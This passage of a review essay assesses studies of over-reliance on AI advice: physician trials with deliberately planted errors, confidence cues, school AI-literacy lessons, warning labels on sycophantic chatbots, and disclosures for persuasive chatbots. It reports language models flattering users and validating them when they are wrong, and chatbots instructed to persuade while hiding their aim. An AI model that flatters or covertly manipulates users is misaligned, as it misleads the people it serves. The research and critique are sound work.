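These averages understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered the scores of physicians who read it, because they include three cases in which both groups had the same good advice, and physicians who never looked at the advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the adjusted loss was 28 points per flawed case. If they also lowered scores only among the 70% of physicians who consulted GPT-4o, the loss for those physicians was about 40 points per flawed case (author's arithmetic).

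### What the trial shows about training

Physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points to the same errors, which would mean the course prevented nearly half of the damage. They might equally have lost the same 14 points as the trained physicians, or fewer if the course made physicians more comfortable with using the model.

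Testing the course itself would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign half of the physicians to take it before the test and the other half to take it afterwards. Everyone would get the same mixture of right and wrong advice during the test. Researchers would need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, to tell better judgment from general caution.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from missing out on good advice. The physicians who received wrong advice seem to have scored about 62% on the three flawed cases, if they matched the other group on the remaining cases. If physicians working alone would have scored 60% on the flawed cases, the errors did no harm compared with having no AI, and the whole gap reflects help that the other group received. If physicians working alone would have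 scored 80%, the wrong advice made performance much worse.

### Whether the machine is to blame

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling the result automation bias, because wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A misleading note from a colleague might have lowered the physicians' scores just as much. The trial cannot rule this out, since both groups received their advice from the same model. Testing whether the source mattered would have required telling some physicians that the same wrong advice came from a colleague.

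The objection also applies to a physician who relies on AI sensibly. If she follows an adviser that is usually right, she will sometimes follow it when it is wrong, and training cannot prevent this when the error is impossible to detect. Qazi and colleagues designed the errors in the AI's advice to be detectable, which makes the physicians' lower scores harder to excuse. But that intention does not establish how many physicians could have found the errors if told to look. The researchers could have measured this by giving a separate group that instruction.

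*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) provides better evidence that physicians can fail to use facts that contradict an AI. In two experiments, physicians trusted an AI's wrong classifications even though they had information that they could have used to override them. In the second experiment, they did not realise that the treatment they were evaluating did not work at all. These results fit the definition of automation bias more closely, although a human expert's classifications might have misled the physicians too.

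The objection matters less to a hospital deciding whether to let its staff use a chatbot than to someone designing a course. A chatbot's mistake is no safer for patients if the same mistake from a colleague would also have misled their doctor. If the problem is misplaced faith in machines, courses should explain how machines fail. But if physicians are poor at noticing when a confident explanation from any source conflicts with the evidence, they may benefit more from practice in testing diagnoses against the findings.

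### What physicians gain from the same model

Physicians may also gain from a model's good advice. According to *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, Rodman and Zwaan argue in *BMJ Quality & Safety* that researchers should ask whether clinicians perform better with AI than alone. Qazi's team had made this comparison in an earlier trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 60 trained physicians to work with or without a language model. According to LUMS, the model was GPT-4o, and the physicians' 20 hours of training included how to recognise AI errors. The 58 who finished had 75 minutes for up to six cases. Those with the model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources, an adjusted difference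 of 27.5 percentage points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

The researchers planted no errors in this trial, so the 27.5-point gain already accounts for any harm from the model's own mistakes. The later trial measured the effect of serious errors in half of the recommendations. If a wrong recommendation causes an average loss of 28 points and only one case in ten has one, the average loss across all cases is 2.8 points. Discouraging physicians from using the model could therefore do more harm than the errors, though each error is still just as dangerous to the patient concerned.

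The narrow interval understates the uncertainty about the size of the gain. In *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, Akhtar (2025) registered a marking scheme that gave two points for the best leading diagnosis and up to two for each correct finding. A physician who had already reached the right diagnosis alone could therefore still earn many points by writing a fuller answer, which is easy with a language model. The two trials also used different scoring, which is a reason not to subtract one's results from the other's.

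GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. They would have scored higher on average by copying its answers, which suggests that they relied on it too little. Part of the gap may instead have arisen because the model's answers were thorough, or because the physicians asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. But LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, apparently because it had missed warning signs or details of the patient's circumstances. A physician who always deferred to the model would have scored lower in those cases.

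The team concluded that AI education is critical, but its study, like the later trial, had no untrained group. An American trial might seem to provide one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4, an older model, and found no significant benefit. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it.

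The contrast is weak evidence that training helps. The American physicians already scored 74% without AI, compared with 42.6% in Pakistan, so they had much less room to improve. The cases, models and marking also differed. The same review describes another trial in which GPT-4 raised 92 physicians' scores on patient-management decisions by 6.5 points, so the benefit seems to depend on the task too.

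A course could teach physicians to reach a diagnosis before opening the AI's recommendation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, reports that physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its advice before forming their own judgment, especially when a language model's explanation came first. Physicians who diagnose first could also reject more good advice, so the course should teach them what kind of evidence ought to change their minds.

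It is also uncertain how far these results apply to real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in a working clinical setting, where researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is some evidence against uncritical copying, but the physicians may also have taken little from the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. The notes alone also cannot show how physicians would have handled a serious error, because the chatbot may not have made one.

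### An accuracy figure and a traffic light

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested whether on-screen cues could help trained physicians decide which advice to doubt. They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations, and the other also saw two cues whenever they opened the advice panel. This time, three recommendations contained serious errors for both groups.

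The cue at the top showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. It was a general warning, the same for every case, but more informative than ChatGPT's usual notice. The second cue was a specific warning that rated the recommendation on screen with a percentage and a red, orange or green light.

To produce the rating, the researchers asked three language models how confident they were in the recommendation and took the average. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registration names them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the three was the model whose advice they were rating. Using several models was meant to reduce the effect of any one model's misplaced confidence. The colour depended on how the average compared with ChatGPT's general accuracy:

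- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's general accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that figure but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. A standard safety warning stayed on screen even then.

Suppose ChatGPT is right on 85% of standard questions. Ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% average 80%, so the light would be red. Ratings of 100%, 95% and 90% average 95%, so the light would be orange.

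Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because all of them had already been trained, the result suggests that the training had left room for improvement. It also adds to the experiments on expressed uncertainty, because these ratings came from an assessment of each recommendation, while researchers in those experiments mostly attached doubt to answers at random.

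The trial cannot show which cue was responsible, because everyone in the treatment group saw both. The light may have directed physicians to the flawed cases. Or the accuracy figure may have reminded them to check every case, which could have made the light unnecessary. The two may also have worked only together, since a rating of 80% means more to someone who knows that the usual figure is 85%. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need four groups, with one seeing both cues, one seeing neither, one seeing only the light, and one seeing only the accuracy figure.

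The gain makes it less likely that the cues simply led physicians to reject more advice of every kind. By the rule for equal drops, that could not have raised the share of correct diagnoses when half of the advice was right. The rule fits this trial only roughly, because physicians could earn points for partly correct answers. The gain also does not show which cue helped, because physicians could have improved either by following the light or by checking every case more thoroughly.

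The cues may be less effective outside the trial. The three models rated text in which the researchers had deliberately planted errors. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may make the same mistake when rating the answer, and so may the other two models. The light would then be orange or green when the physician most needed it to be red. Errors in real use are also presumably rarer than one in two, so there would be fewer errors for the cues to flag and more correct answers that a false red light could cast doubt on.

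### Students who could not tell whether AI had helped

Medical schools could start this training before students see patients. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students. The students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked the possible diagnoses for one case, consulted an AI chatbot, and ranked the diagnoses again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

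Of the 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. The gains were largest among students who had done badly at first. These students had the most room to improve, and some would probably have done better on a second attempt even without the AI. The pilot had no group that reconsidered the case without AI, and none that skipped the lecture, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the AI or what effect the lecture had.

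Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence. The ratings are poor evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true, because a student who changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI was correct to say that it had influenced her. The researchers would have learned more if, before revealing the right diagnosis, they had asked students whether the AI had made their answers better or worse.

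Hayden and colleagues recommend following such exercises with a teacher-led discussion. The 26 students who ended up further from the right diagnosis would have especially useful material to discuss, because they could compare their two rankings and find where the AI had misled them. This would resemble the training in which operators saw a diagnostic aid fail, and might have the same limitation, with students learning to watch only for the kind of mistake they had made.

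## School lessons on the limits of chatbots

School pupils often ask chatbots about things they have only begun to learn, so they can't check the answers against years of knowledge, as physicians can with medical advice. Lessons on how chatbots fail might partly make up for this. Researchers have tested a short text in Estonia and a two-hour workshop in France. The workshop seemed to work better, although the two studies measured different things.

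### A short text in Estonia

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) report an experiment from October 2024 with pupils in their last year of school. They invited 72 schools, ten of which took part, and analysed the answers of 36 pupils aged 18 or 19. Of these pupils, 19 had been randomly assigned to receive a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The other 17 had received only the introduction, which described what ChatGPT is good at.

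The full text explained that ChatGPT predicts one word after another and can sound confident when it is wrong. Screenshots showed real mistakes, such as describing an Estonian statesman as a wrestler. Pupils spent about four minutes reading.

They then tried eight puzzles from a maths competition for pupils several years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of an answer from GPT-4o, which was right on four puzzles and wrong on the other four. Pupils could use that answer or choose from four other options.

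| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong answers | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected right answers | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Overall, pupils followed 52.1% of the wrong answers. The full text did not significantly reduce this over-reliance, but it significantly increased under-reliance (p = 0.025).

The paper's title is too confident for such a small sample. The text could plausibly have done anything from lowering over-reliance by 27 percentage points to raising it by 13 (author's arithmetic). Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because pupils would then have followed fewer wrong answers too. But that explanation is still possible, because the share of right answers that pupils followed fell by 18 points, and an equal fall for wrong answers is within the margin of error.

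The text did include a warning that ChatGPT can fail at even simple maths and logic. This described the puzzles well, but it applied to all eight, so it could not help pupils pick out the four wrong answers. Its advice to ask ChatGPT the same question several times in different words was also hard to follow in the test, because pupils had only a screenshot.

Pupils who rejected a wrong answer often failed to find the right one themselves. They found it on 22 of 69 occasions (32%), not much better than picking one of the four options at random. At that rate, and with half of the advice right, the fall in following wrong advice has to be about three times the fall in following right advice for a lesson to raise pupils' scores. Here it was less than half as large. If both groups corrected errors equally often, pupils who read the full text got about 40% of the puzzles right, compared with 47%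 for the others (author's arithmetic).

The study's design exaggerates this loss. When pupils rejected ChatGPT's answer, the researchers removed it from the options, so pupils who rejected a right answer could not choose it after solving the puzzle themselves.

Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to quick thinking, because pupils who took longer to decide followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers. But these pupils also rejected more of its right answers, so taking longer was associated with doubting the chatbot in general. Telling pupils to slow down might therefore have the same drawback as the text.

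Pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limits. Many may have already known about the limits, in which case the text gave them more reason to worry but little new information. The text's examples will also go out of date, since GPT-4o is now an old model and its successors probably solve more of these puzzles.

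### A workshop in France

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop that gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a chance to practise. It began with how language models produce text and why a fluent reply can be wrong. The class then discussed common faults in replies.

Small groups then worked with prompts, the requests that a user types into a chatbot. Each group received a goal and a first prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory reply. The group tried the prompt, judged the reply, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

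Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to work on six science problems with help from a chatbot that usually ran GPT-4o mini. Each problem came on paper with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace. The researchers had left important information out of half of these prompts without telling the pupils. Other classes that had not attended the workshop did the same problems.

| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) | p-value |
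|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted poor prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% | 0.022 |
| Accepted good prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% | 0.385 |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% | below 0.001 |
| Average mark out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 0.040 |

The first two rows suggest that the workshop made pupils more selective, but the evidence is weak. The workshop's effect on poor prompts did not differ significantly from its effect on good ones (p = 0.228). Pupils' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good prompts from poor ones, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, also not a significant difference. Some of the change could therefore come from pupils becoming more cautious in general.

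The difference in follow-up questions is more convincing. Workshop pupils who accepted a poor prompt were about twice as likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question, and those who did tended to write better final answers. Workshop pupils also seemed better at rewriting prompts. Pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it, while workshop pupils had no such drop.

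None of these measures shows how often pupils relied too much on the chatbot. The suggested prompts came from the researchers' worksheet, so a pupil who accepted a poor one was trusting the worksheet more than the chatbot. Pupils also judged whether each reply was correct, which is closer to reliance. Workshop pupils distinguished more sharply between replies to good and poor prompts. But the researchers did not collect the conversations, in order to protect pupils' privacy, so they could not count how often pupils believed a wrong reply.

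### Weaknesses of the French study

Which classes attended the workshop depended on the school's timetable. The two groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but nobody tested how good they were at science. A difference of one mark out of 20 could easily have existed before the workshop.

Assigning whole classes also makes the results less certain than the p-values imply. Pupils in a class share teachers and influence one another, so they are not independent cases. The analysis allowed for each pupil answering several problems, but not for differences between classes. To illustrate with invented figures, if each class had 25 pupils and differences between classes accounted for 5% of the variation between pupils, the margins of error would be about 1.5 times as wide. The difference in accepting poor prompts would then no longer be significant (p ≈ 0.12), but the difference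 in follow-up questions still would be (p ≈ 0.01).

Absences may also have made the workshop look more effective. Of the 162 pupils who started, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, about a quarter of the workshop group. To be included, workshop pupils had to attend on two days near the end of the school year, while other pupils had to attend on only one. If careless pupils were more likely to miss a day, the remaining workshop pupils would have been more careful than the others even before the workshop. The researchers also dropped 19 pupils who did not finish all six problems.

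A test two days later cannot show whether the habits last. Drivers tended to forget limits of their cruise control that they had read about but never encountered, and pupils may stop asking follow-up questions in the same way if the first reply usually seems good enough. The test also closely resembled the workshop. The subject matter differed, but both times pupils received a task and a ready-made prompt and had to decide whether to change it. Outside the study, they usually have to write the first prompt themselves.

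### What could explain the different results

The workshop was nearly 30 times as long as the reading in Estonia, but a lesson may not need to be long to work. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

The task probably matters more. A French pupil who doubted a reply could ask another question, which took a few seconds and might produce a better answer. An Estonian pupil who doubted a screenshot had to solve a puzzle that most of her classmates got wrong. Similarly, reminders to check a chatbot's answers have seemed to help people who could check them and have made others more cautious.

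The studies measured different things, which could also explain much of the contrast. The Estonian text included advice on writing clear prompts, so its readers might have rejected poor prompts if they had been shown any. The French pupils might have followed GPT-4o's wrong answers as often as the Estonian pupils did if they had been given the same puzzles.

Practice is still a plausible explanation, because the French pupils had rehearsed what to do when a reply was unsatisfactory. This explanation also fits the experiments in which operators who had seen an aid fail checked it more thoroughly than those who had only read a warning. To test it, researchers could randomly assign pupils to two hours of either practice or explanation, then show both groups the same mixture of right and wrong answers from a chatbot they can question.

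Practice in writing prompts may not be enough to make pupils notice wrong answers. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried a practice module in 11 secondary-school classrooms. Pupils became better at writing prompts and more positive about using AI for learning. But Clerc and colleagues describe an earlier study by Abdelghani and others in which pupils who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling good prompts from poor ones.

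### Lessons for adults

Short lessons that describe where a system fails can help adults. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, concluded that tutorials in a suitable form can help some people rely on machine-learning systems more appropriately. In their experiment published a year earlier, telling people that a system might do worse on data unlike its training data reduced over-reliance on the system for such data. Unlike the warning about maths in Estonia, this one gave people a way to tell the more doubtful cases from the rest.

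A lesson could also teach people about their own limits, since someone who overrates her skill may reject advice that is better than her own judgment. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 adults recruited online. Participants answered six logic problems, then four practice problems, then six more. They answered each problem themselves before seeing advice from an AI system, which was right on four of every six problems.

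Half of the participants did the four practice problems as a tutorial, which showed them the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The AI's advice was misleading on two of the problems, so these participants could see its mistakes as well as their own. The other participants did the same problems without feedback.

Before the tutorial, people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged their scores accurately. Overconfidence may have caused this under-reliance, but the link could also arise because the AI was usually right. People who ignored it therefore tended to score badly, and a low score is easier to overestimate.

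The table shows results for the people who had misjudged their scores before they took the tutorial. Relative AI reliance is how often they switched to correct advice, and relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own correct answers.

| | Measure | Before tutorial | After tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had overestimated their scores (50 people) | Correct answers | 46% | 51% |
| | Relative AI reliance | 24% | 36% |
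| | Relative self-reliance | 29% | 52% |
| Had underestimated their scores (37 people) | Correct answers | 73% | 55% |
| | Relative AI reliance | 68% | 45% |
| | Relative self-reliance | 72% | 30% |

The gains among people who had overestimated themselves did not meet the researchers' strict standard for significance, but the losses among those who had underestimated themselves did. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have led this second group to believe mistakenly that they were better than the AI.

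Chance could explain much of this. Suppose a woman thinks she got three of the six problems right when she got five. She counts as underestimating herself, but she may also have been lucky, and she will probably score lower next time with or without a tutorial. People who overestimate themselves will tend to have been unlucky, so they will tend to improve. Both groups did move towards the overall average of 57%. Comparing people who had the tutorial with people who did not is fairer, and it showed no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

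The same problem affects the tutorial's apparent success at correcting people's view of their own skill. Their estimates were off by an average of 1.67 problems out of six before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. But this analysis excluded everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, so the remaining errors had more room to shrink than to grow.

### Whether AI literacy improves self-assessment

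People also need to judge how well they are doing with an AI's help, because someone who thinks her answer is right has little reason to check it. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, found no sign that AI literacy improves this judgment. They had 246 adults answer 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test, using GPT-4o at least once on each. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5.

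Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Ratings on the other two parts, critical appraisal and practical use, were not significantly related to overestimation. People who rated their literacy highly on any of the three parts were more confident on average, but no better at telling which of their answers were right.

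Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The evidence doesn't establish this, because the study's questionnaire recorded how much people thought they knew about AI. Someone who tends to overrate herself will overrate both her knowledge of AI and her test score, even if neither affects the other. Learning about AI might therefore have no effect on overconfidence.

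Using AI may not be the main cause of the overestimation either. In a second experiment with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues promised extra money for accurate estimates and included a group without AI. People with AI overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions on average, and people without it by 3.9.

People can also underestimate themselves after using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Their predictions were too low on average, by 0.9 questions among those who had worked without AI and 0.5 among those who had used it. Feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking had no detectable effect on the accuracy of these predictions.

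Questionnaires may be a poor way to measure AI literacy. In the French study, pupils' answers about AI had almost no correlation with their marks (0.01) and did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot. The Debrief's *Think Your Student Can Pass an AI Literacy Test?* reports that Monash University researchers have developed a test of people's ability to use generative AI, and that they say university students overestimate this ability. Giving people a test like this before the law-school questions would better show whether those who know more about AI are also better judges of their own answers.

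## Warnings about flattery and reminders that a chatbot is not human

A chatbot can mislead someone without getting a fact wrong. If a man describes a quarrel with his sister and the chatbot assures him that he behaved reasonably, he can't look up whether that is true. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. Some warnings now tell users about it, while others tell them that a chatbot is trying to persuade them or that it is not human. None of these warnings covers how often the system makes mistakes.

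### How much harm flattery does

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared flattering and non-flattering AI advice about personal conflicts. People who received the flattering advice were less willing to repair the conflict, but they trusted the AI more and were more likely to want to use it again. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that willingness to apologise or make amends fell by up to 28% after a single exchange. Cheng's team also tested eleven language models on Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the author in 51% of cases.

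Flattering advice can still be useful. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) tested AI advice on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The AI gave more arguments for what each person was already inclined to do, but on average its advice moved people away from their first inclination. Most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. Making the AI more sycophantic reduced this shift away from people's first inclination, so flattery influenced them, but the information in the advice usually mattered more.

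The two results are compatible because Schwardmann's AI was about as sycophantic as leading models usually are, while Cheng's team compared a flattering AI with one that did not flatter. A warning that made people dismiss a typical chatbot's advice altogether could therefore deprive them of useful help.

### Labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a label could reduce the effect of flattery. They had 2,610 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. A banner stayed above the conversation for three of the four groups:

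- The first banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The second said that the chatbot was AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The third repeated the second and said that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table compares each group with the group that had no banner. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and the last two rows include 95% intervals in brackets.

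| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
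| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The flattery warnings clearly made the chatbot less appealing. The evidence for the second half of the paper's title is weaker. Before the experiment, the researchers decided to count a result as a real null only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Neither flattery warning met that standard for people's belief that they were in the right, and only the longer warning met it for willingness to repair the conflict.

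The estimated effects on people's belief that they were right (−0.08 and −0.09) are also close to the effect on perceived objectivity (−0.11), which counts as a success in the same table. If the groups were the same size, the average effect of the two warnings on this belief was about −0.085, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.01 (author's arithmetic). That interval is consistent with no effect and with one about as large as the effects on trust.

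Every group talked to the flattering chatbot, so it is also unclear how much influence the flattery had. A fall of 0.09 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right would undo nearly half of the flattery's effect if flattery had raised that belief by 0.2, but only 15% if it had raised it by 0.6.

Still, there are good reasons to expect these warnings to be weak. Neither warning detectably reduced how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that flattery works partly through those feelings. Cheng's team also found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. The man who quarrelled with his sister may read the banner and accept that the chatbot is favouring him, but he still hasn't heard his sister's side. He might do better to ask the chatbot to make her case, or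 to use one designed to raise it unprompted, which is one of the changes Ibrahim and colleagues propose.

### Warnings that a chatbot is trying to persuade

Warnings about persuasion have had more encouraging results. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments in which Americans talked to an AI instructed to change their political views. In the first, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the second, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

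In the first experiment, warned participants were 1.8 points less persuaded on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.7 to 2.9). In the second, the difference was 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Some participants in the second experiment were also told which way the AI would argue, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning.

Orchinik and Rand combined the experiments and concluded that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, but that figure may be too high. On the original scale, warnings reduced persuasion by 2.1 points across the experiments combined, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points, which suggests a reduction of about a quarter. The averages weight the experiments differently, so the two percentages need not match.

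The percentages also come partly from small groups. With fifteen topics and three groups, the second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination. Some unwarned groups will have changed their views a lot by chance, which makes the warning look more effective on those topics. The method also tends to give those topics more weight. The warnings probably reduced persuasion, but "half" is a rough estimate of how much.

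A second team, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), found a larger reduction with a more revealing message. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies in late July 2026. The chatbot always argued for the policy, using facts and evidence, and had instructions to hide its aim. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the conversation, and a banner during it, saying that the content was AI-generated. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions.

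| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the chatbot more manipulative. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties against it.

It is uncertain which part of the card made the difference. The researchers had presented the conversation to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people without a label had reason to expect persuasion. The card also disclosed the chatbot's position, its method and that it had been instructed to conceal its goal. Learning about the concealment may have put people on guard more than learning that the chatbot had an opinion.

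Some of the contrast between these results and those of the flattery warnings comes from how the researchers measured and reported them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the reduction of nearly seven points was a quarter of a standard deviation. If views in the American experiments were about as spread out, the combined reduction of 2.1 points would be about 0.08 standard deviations (author's arithmetic), almost the same as the supposedly null effect of the flattery warnings on people's belief that they were right. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small change partly because they asked for people's views both before and after the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards whether people thought they were in the right.

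The British result probably reflects a real difference, since its estimated effect lies outside the intervals for both flattery warnings. This may be because people mind being manipulated by a campaign more than being agreed with, or because the card described what this chatbot would do, while the flattery banner described only what it "may" do.

Less persuasion is also not always better. The political topics in these experiments mostly had reasonable arguments on both sides, so researchers could not judge whether people were wrong to change their minds. Talking with AI can lead people to give up conspiracy theories, and a warning might make those conversations less effective. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI and took this as a sign that the warning was targeted. But trust scores are a poor measure of whether people still accept good arguments. Testing that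 would require giving the same warning to people who talk to an honest chatbot and to people who talk to a misleading one.

A warning that quotes a chatbot's instructions also depends on the honesty of whoever wrote them. A fraudster will not willingly reveal his instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. European law already requires political advertisers to identify their sponsors, and the researchers suggest applying the same reasoning to persuasive chatbots.

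### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to let people work out for themselves why chatbots can be persuasive, rather than giving them a conclusion about how chatbots behave, as a warning does. In their fifteen-minute tutorial, LLMimic, users play a language model in training. They first predict the next word in a sentence, then learn to imitate example answers, and finally choose between two acceptable replies according to which would earn a higher reward. Their score changes with each choice.

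In December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to either LLMimic or a video about the history of AI. Each person then interacted with one of three AI agents, all running on GPT-4o. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money by any means, and the third recommended hotels while promoting a "featured" one.

People who had used LLMimic rated their own AI literacy higher than those who had watched the video, averaging 55.2 versus 51.4 on a ten-question scale. Their odds of being persuaded were also 42% lower, which is a large effect if accurate. In the video group, 32.4% agreed to pay the agent whose only aim was to get money, and a 42% reduction in the odds would lower this to about 22% (author's arithmetic). But the interval for the reduction runs from about 1% to 66%, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.045).

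The improvement in literacy does not seem to explain the resistance. People who rated their literacy higher were no less likely to be persuaded, and the tutorial did not change trust in AI any more than the video did. Fan and colleagues conclude that their questionnaires missed whatever had changed. LLMimic may have worked partly because it also taught people about persuasion directly. They saw examples of manipulation, wrote persuasive messages about losing weight, and learned how chatbots use emotional appeals. A short lesson on sales tactics, with no mention of how models learn, might have worked just as well, and comparing the two would show whether the role-play adds anything.

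The tutorial also did not clearly make people better at telling good requests from bad ones. Persuasion was lower in all three situations, including the request for a children's charity. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had used LLMimic gave more to the charity and less to the agent that asked for money for itself, which may suggest some discernment. But these groups were small and left out everyone who had refused, and all participants knew that no real money would leave their account.

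### Labels that name AI as the source

Much chatbot regulation concerns a simpler message, that the user is talking to a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is strong evidence that this message does little to protect adults from persuasion in a short conversation. They decided beforehand that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and their results ruled out anything larger.

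Of those shown the label, 97.8% remembered it, so people had not simply missed it. They already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% or 99% said so afterwards.

A label might matter more when people do not already know the source, but there is little evidence of this so far. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They also cite a 2025 study by Boissin and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI were about as persuasive when people believed they were talking to a human. Labels could still help social media readers recognise AI-produced posts, but would not necessarily make them harder to persuade.

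### What the laws require

New York and California both passed laws in 2025 on companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing personal conversation and not just for answering questions. Both laws make companies have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. They also require the following notices:

| Law | Who must receive a notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025 | Every user | At the start of an interaction, though not necessarily more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues |
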